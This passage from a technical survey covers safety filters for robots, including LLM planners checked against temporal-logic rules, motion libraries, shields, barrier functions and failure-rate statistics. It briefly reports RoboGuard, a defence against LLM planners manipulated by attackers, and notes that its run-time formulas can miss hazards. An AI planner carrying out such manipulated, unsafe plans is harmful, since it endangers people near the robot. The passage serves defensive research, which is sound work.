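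The filter can choose among several plans generated at once, as FLoRA does with 15, instead of rejecting one and waiting for another. It still needs a minimum robustness margin so that it can reject them all. Among the plans that meet the margin, it is better to choose by the planner's own measure, such as travel time, than by highest robustness, because near a person the most robust plan is to stand still.

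The filter can also repair the plan. Lowering the final speed in plan A from 0.4 to 0.35 m/s raises its robustness to 0.15, which is just enough. The filter must then recheck the repaired plan against every rule, because the slower cart may fall below a minimum speed or reach a crossing at a worse moment.

Sometimes no plan can satisfy all the rules. For example, when the cart is in a crossing lane with a person 1.5 m away, one rule limits it to at most 0.5 m/s near people, while another requires at least 0.8 m/s in crossing lanes. The table gives the robustness of both rules for four constant speeds.

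| Speed (m/s) | Speed near people | Speed in crossing lanes | Smaller of the two | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The usual robustness value for satisfying both rules is the smaller of their two individual values. A filter that chose the speed with the highest such value would pick 0.65 m/s and break both rules. Adding the two values does not help either, because the sum is the same at every speed.

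If the rule about people has top priority, the filter keeps only the plans that satisfy it with the required margin of 0.15, which here means speeds up to 0.35 m/s. Among those, it picks the plan that breaks the crossing rule least, so it would choose 0.30 m/s from the four speeds in the table. Someone has to set the priority order before the robot enters the crossing lane, and the filter should log each time it relaxes a rule.

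### Plans written by language models

A language model usually plans in symbolic steps, such as "open the fridge" or "walk to the bathroom". These steps don't include the distances or speeds needed to compute robustness, so the filter uses an automaton to check their order.

One rule in Yang and colleagues' work is that the robot must not pick up the pie before it has put the salmon in the freezer. Until the salmon is in the freezer, picking up the pie would put the automaton in its violated state, so the filter removes that action from the planner's choices.

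Other rules depend on how the plan ends. The rule "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it" allows the robot to open the fridge as long as it can still close it. The verdict stays undecided until the planner declares the task finished. If the fridge is still open then, the plan fails.

In this system, a person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and a person who knows LTL checks the formulas. Yang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 as the planner on 20 simulated household tasks, each with five rules, and on a real robot. They report that the system strictly followed the rules. They measured broken rules and completed tasks, but not how many safe actions the filter refused. The filter got each object's location and whether the fridge was open directly from the simulator, whereas a real robot has to work this out from its sensors.

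*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system for protecting against a planner that an attacker has manipulated. RoboGuard's designer writes general safety rules in plain text. A second language model, shielded from the attacker's prompts, turns them into temporal-logic formulas for the robot's current surroundings. For example, "stay out of areas where people are working" might become "never enter aisle 4". An automaton then checks the plan against the formulas. If they conflict, RoboGuard keeps as much of the plan as the safety rules allow.

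With RoboGuard, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out under attack fell from 92.3% to under 2.5%. Ravichandran and colleagues say that this did not compromise performance on safe plans. RoboGuard writes its formulas at run time, so nobody checks them first, unlike in the system of Yang and colleagues. If the second model leaves out aisle 4, a plan to drive through that aisle breaks no formula, and the automaton will accept it.

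Checks on paths and speeds can miss some dangers, such as a robot arm that follows a collision-free path and drops a phone into a bowl of water. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a 2026 position paper, separates action safety, which covers physical limits, from decision safety, which concerns whether an action suits the situation. Dropping the phone into the water violates only decision safety.

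*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a safety filter with 13 rules written as ordinary sentences, such as one to keep electrical devices out of liquids. A model called Jev uses camera images to score the safety of the user's instruction, each proposed action, and each release or pour just before it happens. The filter rejects anything that scores at or below a threshold. If it rejects an action, the planner has to find another.

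The score resembles a robustness value, but it does not measure distance from breaking a rule, and no formal check supports it. Each call to Jev also takes 1.5 to 2 s, thousands of times longer than an STL monitor takes to process one sample.

Zhu and colleagues tested four planners on 92 simulated tasks, three times each. "Harm" includes situations that would probably have caused damage without intervention.

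| Planner | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |

Only part of this improvement comes from the filter, because the planners also received the 13 rules when LEASH was on and no rules when it was off. Jev blocked only about half of the harmful instructions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves.

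Zhu and colleagues report that the check on instructions rarely blocked an acceptable one. Their accuracy figures imply that Jev blocked about 3 of 219 acceptable instructions when GPT-6 Astra was the planner. They have no such figure for actions, because the robot never carried out an action that the filter refused, so nobody could label it safe or unsafe. The reported accuracy of over 99% for these two planners therefore covers only actions that the filter allowed.

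Other results suggest that Jev refused many safe actions. In tasks where the planner had to find a safe way to do something, such as carrying a cup around a laptop, GPT-6 Astra succeeded safely in 60% of runs with Jev as the reviewer. When GPT-6 Luna reviewed the actions instead, the rate rose to 87%, still without harm, but each review took about 12 s.

On a real robot arm, four of the five planners tested caused no harm with LEASH in 13 runs each. With so few runs, a planner with a true harm rate of 10% would still cause no harm about a quarter of the time. All four failed to complete the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and placing a knife near one. They had also declined both tasks without LEASH, so LEASH was probably not the main cause of the failures.

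### A library of motions checked in advance

An STL monitor checks one predicted trace, but a gust of wind or a slightly different starting position would produce a different one. Reachability analysis can cover all of these traces together, but it is usually too slow to run on each new plan. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) therefore do the analysis before the robot starts work.

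Generative motion planners are large neural networks that produce paths from inputs such as images or instructions. With millions of parameters, they are too big for current verification tools. Nath and colleagues instead verify a much smaller network, of at most about 100 neurons, that steers the robot along a given path. They build the library as follows:

1. Ask the large planner for a path and discard it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
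2. Compute a region that contains every position the robot could reach while the small network follows this path, for all allowed starting states and all disturbances up to a fixed size.
3. Store the path if that region avoids every obstacle and ends inside the goal.
4. Repeat until the library is large enough.

When the robot runs, the large planner proposes a path as usual. A program finds the closest stored path, and the robot follows that instead. The filter does not need to check whether the proposed path is safe, because the robot never follows it.

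Running many simulations is a weaker alternative to step 2. In one test, a million random simulations of a quadcopter produced only seven collisions, which a test with fewer simulations could easily have missed. The computed region overlapped the obstacle, which immediately showed that a collision might be possible.

Nath and colleagues compared the library's stored paths with the planners' unverified ones. For a simulated quadcopter, 78.5% of the paths from one planner were safe if the quadcopter followed them exactly, and 94.4% were safe when the small network did the steering. When a vision-language model planned for a wheeled robot, 16% of 50 trials were safe. In each case, the stored paths were verified as safe for every allowed starting state. This guarantee depends on the model of the robot's motion and the assumed limit on disturbances.

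Verifying a path took from 52 s for a simple wheeled robot to 2,153 s (about 36 minutes) for a quadcopter moving in three dimensions. If an obstacle appears later, the program only has to check whether the obstacle overlaps the stored regions. This check took 0.12 s in the test.

With a library, the equivalent of a false reject occurs when the robot replaces a safe plan with a noticeably different one. If the library contains only paths to the left of a pallet, a cart will go left even when its planner proposes a safe path to the right. A larger library makes this less likely. Suppose one in ten of the planner's paths is close enough to the one it now proposes, and all of these close paths can pass verification. Then, by Nath and colleagues' formula, drawing 30 paths gives a 95% chance that the library contains a close match.

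An engineer supplied the obstacles and limits in these tests, but they could also come from a learned rule. The strict cart rule would fit, because it divides states into allowed and forbidden ones. A rule with a deadline would not fit directly, because whether a state is allowed depends on what happened earlier. The library also has no usable path if a new obstacle blocks every stored one, or if the robot starts from a state that none of them covers.

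## Filtering control commands and choosing a fallback

Suppose the cart is moving at 1.2 m/s towards a person who is standing still, and its brakes can slow it by 0.7 m/s every second. The cart rule allows at most 0.5 m/s within 2 m of the person. Slowing from speed v to 0.5 m/s takes (v² − 0.5²) / (2 × 0.7) metres, which is 0.85 m at 1.2 m/s, so the cart must start braking 2.85 m from the person. A filter that checked only whether the cart was breaking the rule now would pass every command until the cart reached 2 m, and the cart would be 1.15 m from the person by the time it slowed to 0.5 m/s.

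If the person walks towards the cart at 1 m/s, the cart must start braking even earlier, at 3.85 m, because the person covers another metre during the 1 s it takes to brake.

### Safe sets, invariance and recursive feasibility

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the rule now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the robot can go on obeying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. For the cart, a speed above 0.5 m/s is in the safe set only if

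d ≥ 2 + (v² − 0.25) / 1.4.

A set of states is invariant under a controller if a robot that starts in the set stays in it while that controller runs. The cart's safe set is invariant under full braking. For example, if the cart is 2.85 m away and moving at 1.2 m/s when it starts braking fully, half a second later it is 2.34 m away and moving at 0.85 m/s, which is still just inside the set. The constraint set is not invariant, because a cart 2.1 m away and moving at 1.5 m/s will leave it under any controller.

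Invariance gives the filter recursive feasibility, which Hobbs and colleagues call viability. From every state in an invariant set, some available command keeps the robot in the set, so a filter that permits only such commands will always have one to permit. The filter has to check the state that a command leads to, because the robot moves between decisions. With ten commands a second, a cart at 2.9 m that holds its speed of 1.2 m/s will be at 2.78 m at the next decision. That state is outside the set, so the filter must refuse the command to hold that speed when the cart is at 2.9 m.

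The safe set depends on the machine as well as the rule. If a heavy load cuts the cart's braking to 0.5 m/s², the cart needs 1.19 m to slow down instead of 0.85 m, and a filter that still uses the old figure will let it get too close. A rule with learned thresholds, such as 2 m and 0.5 m/s, normally describes only the constraint set, so a command filter also needs a model of the brakes to use it.

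There are three common ways to build such a filter. In the examples and tests below, people supplied the rules, except in the work of two groups that learned a safe set from demonstrations.

### A shield computed in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the safe set before the robot starts work. They start from a rule in the form of an automaton and a simplified model of the surroundings with finitely many states. They treat the two together as a game in which the surroundings produce an observation, the robot picks an action, and the robot loses if it ever breaks the rule. Solving the game takes three steps:

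1. Mark every combination of automaton state and model state in which the rule is broken.
2. Mark every further combination in which some possible observation would leave the robot with only actions that lead to marked combinations.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.

The unmarked combinations form the safe set. At run time the filter, called a shield, permits an action only if it leads to an unmarked combination.

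Their example is a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of the fastest inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. The 93-litre limit comes from solving the game, which had 602 states, and is not written into the rule.

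A shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions, or it can check the action the controller chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with a finished controller, without modifying it. If the controller ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues designed the method for controllers that learn by trial and error. They warn that the shield must stay on after training, because a controller whose unsafe choices were always replaced may never have learned to avoid them.

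Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only when the model allows a violation to follow. How often the shield interferes therefore depends on how coarse the model is. For example, a model that divides distance into steps of 0.5 m cannot distinguish a cart at 2.95 m from one at 2.5 m, so the shield will make the cart brake too early.

The guarantee also ends when the model turns out to be wrong. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, an observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the robot, so the shield permits every action from then on. This is mathematically sound, but on a real robot such an observation is a good reason to switch to a fallback.

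### Control barrier functions

A shield needs a finite list of states, whereas distance and speed vary continuously. A control barrier function h handles them directly. It is a function of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside. For the cart at speeds above 0.5 m/s, a suitable function is

h = d − 2 − (v² − 0.25) / 1.4,

which is the distance the cart can still cover before it has to brake fully. The filter permits a command only if

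rate of change of h ≥ −k·h,

where k is a positive number that the engineer chooses. (The general version replaces k·h with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

If a is the commanded acceleration, the cart's distance falls at rate v and its speed changes at rate a, so h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/0.7). Substituting this into the inequality gives

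a ≤ 0.7 (k·h/v − 1).

The table shows the highest acceleration that the filter permits at 1.2 m/s. Negative values mean braking.

| d (m) | h (m) | Limit with k = 1 (m/s²) | Limit with k = 2 (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 1.15 | −0.03 | 0.64 |
| 3.50 | 0.65 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| 3.00 | 0.15 | −0.61 | −0.53 |
| 2.85 | 0.00 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

With k = 1, the cart starts to slow down gently at about 4 m. With k = 2, it keeps its speed for longer and then brakes harder.

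In every control cycle, the filter then picks the command closest to the proposed one, usually by minimising the squared difference, from all commands that satisfy the inequality and stay within the motors' limits. At 3.5 m with k = 1, it changes a proposed acceleration of 0.2 m/s² to −0.32 m/s² and leaves a proposed −0.5 m/s² unchanged. For the cart, this only means taking the smaller of two numbers. For a robot with several motors, the optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

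The obvious choice, h = d − 2, would not work because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the acceleration. No command would therefore affect the inequality at that instant. A learned limit on distance has this problem whenever the robot's commands set forces or accelerations. Hobbs and colleagues say the main difficulty of the method is finding a large enough safe set. For one cart and one stationary person, school physics gives a formula for this set, but for an arm with seven joints there may be no formula.

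### Accepting a command only if a safe continuation exists

A predictive filter avoids describing the whole safe set. It needs a backup controller and a small set of states, the backup set, in which that controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For the cart, the backup controller is full braking and the backup set is standing still. Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm that does the following in each cycle:

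1. Predict the state that the proposed command leads to.
2. Simulate the backup controller from that state.
3. Accept the command if the simulated motion obeys the rule throughout and ends in the backup set. Otherwise, apply the backup controller now.

Suppose the cart is at 3.0 m, moves at 1.2 m/s and receives a command to hold that speed for 0.1 s. The command would take it to 2.88 m, and full braking from there would slow it to 0.5 m/s by 2.03 m, so the filter accepts the command. In the next cycle, the same command would take the cart to 2.76 m, and full braking from there would slow it to 0.5 m/s only at 1.91 m. The filter rejects this command and brakes instead. Before accepting the previous command, it had already checked that braking from 2.88 m works.

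This gives recursive feasibility without a formula for the safe set. Simulating a few seconds is enough to ensure safety at all later times, since the robot can stay in the backup set once it arrives. The backup controller can be a neural network that sometimes fails, because if it finds no safe continuation in one cycle, the robot follows the last continuation that passed the safety check. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) note in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that other predictive filters search for the safe command closest to the proposed one instead of switching to a backup.

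The method's weak point is its prediction, because noise and model errors matter more as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. Engineers can shorten the simulation by computing a larger backup set in advance. The method suits rules whose thresholds may change after new learning, because engineers only have to change the rule inside the simulation, whereas they would have to recompute a shield or barrier function.

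### Learning a barrier function from demonstrations

*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) learns h from recorded states and the command an expert gave in each. It assumes that engineers know exactly how the machine moves and can specify which states are forbidden, such as two aircraft being too close. The method learns a region in which the machine can keep obeying a limit that somebody has supplied, so it doesn't find the cart's 2 m limit itself.

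The learning program draws a small ball of radius ε around each recorded state. The balls together form the region where it will try to prove safety. It then fills a thin layer around that region with artificial samples labelled "unsafe", which need no expert commands and may be harmless in reality. Finally, it looks for a smooth function h that meets three conditions with some margin:

- h is positive at the recorded states, except those too close to the layer.
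- h is negative at the samples in the layer.
- At every recorded state, the expert's command satisfies the barrier inequality.

These conditions cover only the samples. The proof extends them to the states in between by limiting how fast the functions can change, a limit known as a Lipschitz constant. If the barrier inequality holds with a margin γ at a recorded state, and the gap between its two sides shrinks by at most L per unit of distance, then the inequality holds everywhere within γ/L of that state. The radius ε must therefore be no larger than γ/L. In a two-dimensional test, ε was about 0.017 and the margin was 0.01, so L could be at most about 0.6. Robey and colleagues verified that all the conditions held in that test.

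The learned safe set was much smaller than the set the rule allowed, which included every position with both coordinates at most 1. The learned set was a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of 0.4. The area inside the ring was also safe, but it contained artificial samples labeled "unsafe". Robey and colleagues suggest leaving these samples out where the robot could escape only through the ring, since the filter would act there anyway. The demonstrations came from a controller that already used a hand-written barrier function, so the test shows that the proof can work, but not that ordinary logs would be good enough.

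Ordinary logs can leave gaps in coverage because the number of samples needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten values per variable, two variables require 100 samples, and the six that Robey and colleagues use for a pair of aircraft require a million. Demonstrations can reduce the number needed by concentrating on the useful part of the space, but a fleet that drives the same aisles every day adds millions of samples without filling the gaps.

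The log also has to include commands that move the robot away from danger. The more directly an expert steers away from the boundary, the easier it is to find a smooth h. A log in which carts pass people at a steady speed contains few such commands. The log may also lack commands altogether, or contain commands that another filter replaced before they reached the motors.

Smoothness is hard to establish when h is a neural network. Computing the network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, although good upper bounds exist. The proof also requires the rate at which the slope of h changes. Robey and colleagues knew of no general method for finding this rate except sampling, which can miss the worst case.

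Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, drop the assumption of an exact model. Their method requires bounds on the errors in the model of the machine and the state estimate, and the learned function must work for all errors within those bounds. They tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a controller that used camera images.

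The method still requires enough data and smoothness, and it also assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state. The case of the person crouching behind a pallet violates this assumption. The method also needs error bounds, and bounds estimated from finite data hold only with some probability.

### Switching to a fallback

A robot is usually already moving when a command is refused, so it needs a fallback. The Simplex design, a form of runtime assurance, switches control from the primary controller to a backup controller when a monitor predicts trouble.

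Hobbs and colleagues discuss when to switch from the backup controller back to the primary one. If the switch happens as soon as the danger has passed, the primary controller may repeat the same command and trigger the backup again, making the robot jerk back and forth and wear out its motors. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a release condition holds, such as a clear path or an operator's approval. A barrier function avoids most of this repeated switching because its corrections grow gradually as the robot approaches the boundary.

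The usual fallback is to stop, but some machines cannot. A fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup set can consist of circular paths that stay clear of terrain and other aircraft. For a spacecraft near another one, Hobbs and colleagues use orbits that keep it circling the other at a safe distance with its engines off.

Stopping can be dangerous for a cart too, because a forklift may hit it if it stops in a crossing lane. Engineers can leave crossing lanes out of the backup set, and a predictive filter will then let the cart enter a crossing only if the fallback can take it out again. This fails if somebody steps into the exit, so where that might happen, the fallback needs a second manoeuvre, such as reversing. Hobbs and colleagues also describe an automatic aircraft collision-avoidance system that chooses among nine manoeuvres.

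Fallbacks can also conflict. One design for aircraft responds to the most urgent danger first, so it may climb to avoid the ground and leave its permitted airspace. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the airspace violation, but it is more expensive to build. In either design, the fallback depends on working sensors, so Auto GCAS does not act when a system it relies on has failed.

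### Braking along the intended path

Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which are neural networks trained on human demonstrations to turn random noise into a short sequence of actions. If a filter pushes such a robot sideways to avoid a person, the robot may end up in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, and the network may fail to finish the task from there. Römer and colleagues therefore keep the robot on the path the network generated and change only its speed.

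The PACS filter turns each sequence of actions into a smooth trajectory. At each safety step, it takes the next piece of that trajectory, adds a stop along the same path, and uses reachability analysis to check the result against everywhere the person could be by then. The robot continues if the check passes and otherwise follows the last stopping maneuver that passed. The network receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still resemble its training data when the robot slows down.

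The rules come from a technical specification for robots that work with people. In one mode, the robot must be stationary whenever contact is possible. In the other, it may touch a person if its energy stays below a limit. The limits were 0.265 J for a hand that can move away, 0.014 J for a hand that could be trapped, and 0.001 J near the eye. The guarantee assumes bounds on the person's speed and acceleration, on measurement errors and delays, and on how far the arm strays from its trajectory.

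Römer and colleagues ran each combination of task and network 30 times on a real arm, with and without the filter. SmolVLA is a small model that also accepts instructions in words.

| Task | Success without filter | Success with filter | Time in violation without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks next to a person | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a hand | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Taking a block from a hand (SmolVLA) | 77% | 80% | 41% |
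| Feeding with a fork | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The robot had no recorded violations with the filter. A violation here means that the robot could have reached the person with too much energy, so the last column doesn't show how often the robot hit someone. The measured feeding runs used a printed face instead of a person.

In the sorting task, a filter with a control barrier function succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 80% for PACS. The barrier-function filter often pushed the arm to places from which the network did not recover, which explains its lower score. In three simulated tasks, the barrier function averaged 4% and PACS averaged 69% to 72%, depending on the safety mode. The same setup with braking switched off scored 70%, so braking had almost no effect on the success rate. But the robot's original controller, without any protection, scored 91%. Römer and colleagues attribute most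 of this gap to translating hand movements into joint movements, which their filter requires.

Braking along the path works best when the obstacle moves away. If someone leaves a box in the way, the arm will stop in front of it and stay there. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

### Violations that remain with a shield

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of command filter on 900 simulated episodes from LIBERO-Safety, a set of tasks in which a robot arm must avoid objects on a table or a hand in its way. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, control the arm. The filter's rules are geometric and use distances from a depth camera. They were not learned from logs.

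The shield first removes from the camera's 3D points everything the arm is supposed to touch, such as the object to pick up and the place to put it. It then predicts where the gripper and any carried object will be over the next five actions, which take a quarter of a second. It releases only the actions before the first one that would bring either of them within 6.67 cm of a remaining point. That distance is a 1.51 cm margin plus the furthest the arm can move in five actions, so it serves the same purpose as the cart's braking distance. If even the first action comes too close, the arm retreats upwards and away from the nearest obstacle point, and the shield checks again. The retreat is based only on that point, so it could bring the arm closer to something else.

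In the table, an episode counts as a violation if the robot breaks at least one safety constraint, and as a success if it completes the task without breaking any. The first row is for a model that its developers had further trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations.

| Controller | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
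| π0.5, safety-trained | 52.6% | 6.1% | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| π0.5, original | 71.1% | 22.7% | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 17.2% | 6.9% | 14.8% |
| VLAct | 69.3% | 26.1% | 4.3% | 13.9% |

Even in the best case, about 55 of the 900 episodes contained a violation. With the same shield, almost four times as many episodes had a violation when the controller was the original π0.5 as when it was the safety-trained version. An error rate measured with one controller therefore doesn't apply to another.

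For the safety-trained model, the shield mostly replaced violations with unfinished tasks. By subtraction, the share of episodes with neither a violation nor a success rose from 22.1% to 68.3%. Some of the unshielded episodes with violations may also have completed the task, but the published figures do not show how many, so the total number of completed tasks lost to the shield is unknown.

On the hardest hand-avoidance tasks with the safety-trained model, VLSA, a rival filter based on a barrier function, had a higher success rate than CarryOn's shield (29.3% versus 16.0%) but left violations in more episodes (54.0% versus 3.3%).

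The shield may be too slow to work well around moving people. Its distance check took 21 ms on average, but processing the camera images took 171 ms. In 171 ms, a person's hand moving at 1 m/s covers 17 cm, far more than the 6.67 cm threshold. The shield predicts the motion of the robot's arm but not of the person's hand.

Wang and colleagues report that all 20 runs with the shield on a real arm with one obstacle added finished without contact, while none of the 20 runs without it did. This is clear evidence that the shield helps in that setup, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a 10% failure rate.

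## What can be guaranteed, and on which assumptions

Tested filters still let some violations through, so engineers need to know what a filter guarantees and under what conditions. Under a deductive guarantee, a hazard cannot occur as long as certain premises hold. A statistical guarantee bounds how often failures occur, as long as future operation resembles the tests. Logs can directly support a statistical guarantee, but only parts of a deductive one.

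### Six premises

The strongest deductive guarantee for a rule filter is that no hazard covered by the rules occurs, provided that the robot starts in a safe state and six premises hold:

1. The error in the state estimate stays within a known bound, and the filter allows for the worst state within that bound.
2. The robot and everything around it move as the model predicts, within its limits on disturbances.
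3. Behaviour that obeys the rules excludes the hazard.
4. From every state the filter allows, a permitted action exists (recursive feasibility).
5. The monitor evaluates the rules correctly and finishes before the command takes effect.
6. The fallback works whenever the filter calls on it.

The proof takes one control cycle at a time and assumes that the robot starts the cycle in a safe state. By premises 1 and 2, the filter can work out every state that a command could lead to. By premise 5, it releases the command only if all those states are safe. If it refuses the command, a permitted action is available by premise 4, and the fallback carries it out by premise 6. Either way, the robot is in a safe state at the next cycle, so it never breaks the rules, and by premise 3 the hazard never occurs.

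Each assumption affects the numbers in the filter. At 1.2 m/s, the cart from the earlier example has to start braking 2.85 m from a person. If its sensor can overstate the distance by up to 0.2 m, the cart has to start braking when the sensor reads 3.05 m. If the maximum sensor error is unknown, no braking distance can be proven long enough.

| Premise | What logs can show | What has to come from elsewhere |
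|---|---|---|
| Bounded estimation error | past errors, if a better sensor recorded the true values | the largest possible error |
| Motion model | braking and people's movements so far | limits for conditions that the log lacks |
| Rules exclude the hazard | accidents that happened although the cart obeyed the rules | a list of hazards, and a proof that the rules prevent them |
| A permitted action exists | states in which the filter found none | a calculation that covers all allowed states |
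| Correct and punctual monitor | past running times | a proof about the code and a limit on its running time |
| Working fallback | how past interventions ended | deliberate tests, because interventions are rare |

A single record can refute a premise, but logs of any size cannot prove that it will hold in all future operation. The same is true of searching a simulator for violations, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification and class among the methods that give weaker guarantees than verification. Learning from logs mainly supplies a candidate rule for premise 3 and measurements for premises 1 and 2.

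Those measurements are still useful because the premises do not all have to be certain. Suppose the sensor exceeds its assumed error in at most 1% of runs, the brakes fall short of the model in at most 1%, and the other premises always hold. Then a hazard covered by the guarantee occurs in at most 2% of runs, whether or not the two faults are related. If engineers have 95% confidence in each 1% limit, they can have at least 90% confidence that both hold.

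Engineers can also check some assumptions while the robot runs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each assumption, the signal that tests it, the threshold at which it no longer holds, the response and the deadline for that response. For example, a test for worn brakes is useless if it warns only when the cart is already too close to stop.

Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the robot runs it 100 times independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that repeatedly tests whether a learned barrier function still meets its condition, and keeps the chance of any false alarm during an episode below a chosen level. This guarantee limits unnecessary stops, but not how often the monitor misses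 a barrier function that no longer works.

### What a clean record proves

If a cart fails each trial independently with probability p, the probability that it succeeds in all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A cart with a failure rate of 1% or more would therefore complete 300 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time, so engineers who observe 300 such trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

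In general, n trials without a failure put the rate below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

This is why CarryOn's 20 failure-free runs on a real arm could not rule out a 10% failure rate. Doctors face the same problem with rare complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a seminal discussion of why zero observed events do not mean zero risk.

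If one trial fails, the exact calculation, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, requires 473 trials instead of 300 for the 1% limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies this bound to robot controllers and similar software. It treats the confidence level as a matter of statistical uncertainty and the failure rate that the user is willing to tolerate as a decision about risk. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of failure-free trials needed from about 300 to 459, while lowering the tolerated rate from 1% to 0.1% at 95% confidence increases it to about 3,000.

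Demonstrating a rate of one in a million takes a long time even for a busy fleet. If 50 carts each pass people 200 times a day, they need 300 days to make 3 million passes. Engineers also have to leave the system unchanged during that time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that changing the control rate or the observation history changes the system under test. It also warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. If the same worker walks down the same aisle 300 times, those passes may provide little evidence about anyone else.

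### When the rule was chosen to fit the data

The figure of 300 applies to a rule that engineers fixed before the trials. A learning program picks a rule because it fits the data, and if there are many candidates, a bad one may fit by luck.

Take a rule that misjudges more than a fraction ε of new encounters. The probability that it agrees with n independent examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). If there are M candidates, the probability that at least one such bad rule fits all the examples is at most M times as large, or M·e^(−εn). Requiring this to be at most δ gives

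n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 10,000 candidates, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the result is (ln 10,000 + ln 20) / 0.01, or about 1,221 examples. That is about four times as many as for a single fixed rule.

The number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, M. If a learner chooses among 200 speed limits and 300 distance thresholds for the cart, it has 60,000 candidates and needs 1,400 examples. For the longest candidate lists in Roy and Huang's tests, with 5.1 million formulas, it would need about 1,845. But M has to include every rule the learner could have returned. If engineers look at the results, add a predicate and run the learner again on the same data, the new candidates count too.

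The examples must also be independent. A ten-minute drive sampled every 0.5 s gives 1,200 samples, but they all come from one cart, one route and perhaps one pedestrian, so they are far from 1,200 independent examples.

A rule that allows everything can still have a low overall error rate, as in the unbalanced driving data described earlier. To keep false accepts below 1% of unsafe encounters, the learner needs 1,221 unsafe examples. World2Rules had 300 accident reports and discarded some evidence it could not fit, so this formula gives no guarantee for its rules.

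The formula requires a rule that fits every example. If the best rule still misjudges some examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²). With the same numbers, engineers would need about 61,000 examples to be confident that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the observed one.

Holding back some data is usually more efficient. If the learner never sees 299 of the encounters and the finished rule judges all of them correctly, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, however many candidates the learner searched. These encounters can be used for only one such test, because if the rule fails and engineers adjust it until it passes, the encounters have become training data.

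### A margin from past prediction errors

A plan filter also needs to know how far to trust its predictions. Plans A and B for the cart had predicted robustness of 0.10 and 0.30, and the filter required a margin of 0.15. Conformal prediction can supply such a margin from past errors, as Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, showed for STL rules:

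1. Take k past runs that nobody used to train the predictor.
2. For each run, calculate the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
3. Sort these errors. For a permitted failure probability δ, the margin is the error at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. Pass a new run only if its predicted robustness exceeds the margin.

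With 99 past runs and δ = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 0.15, plan A fails and plan B passes.

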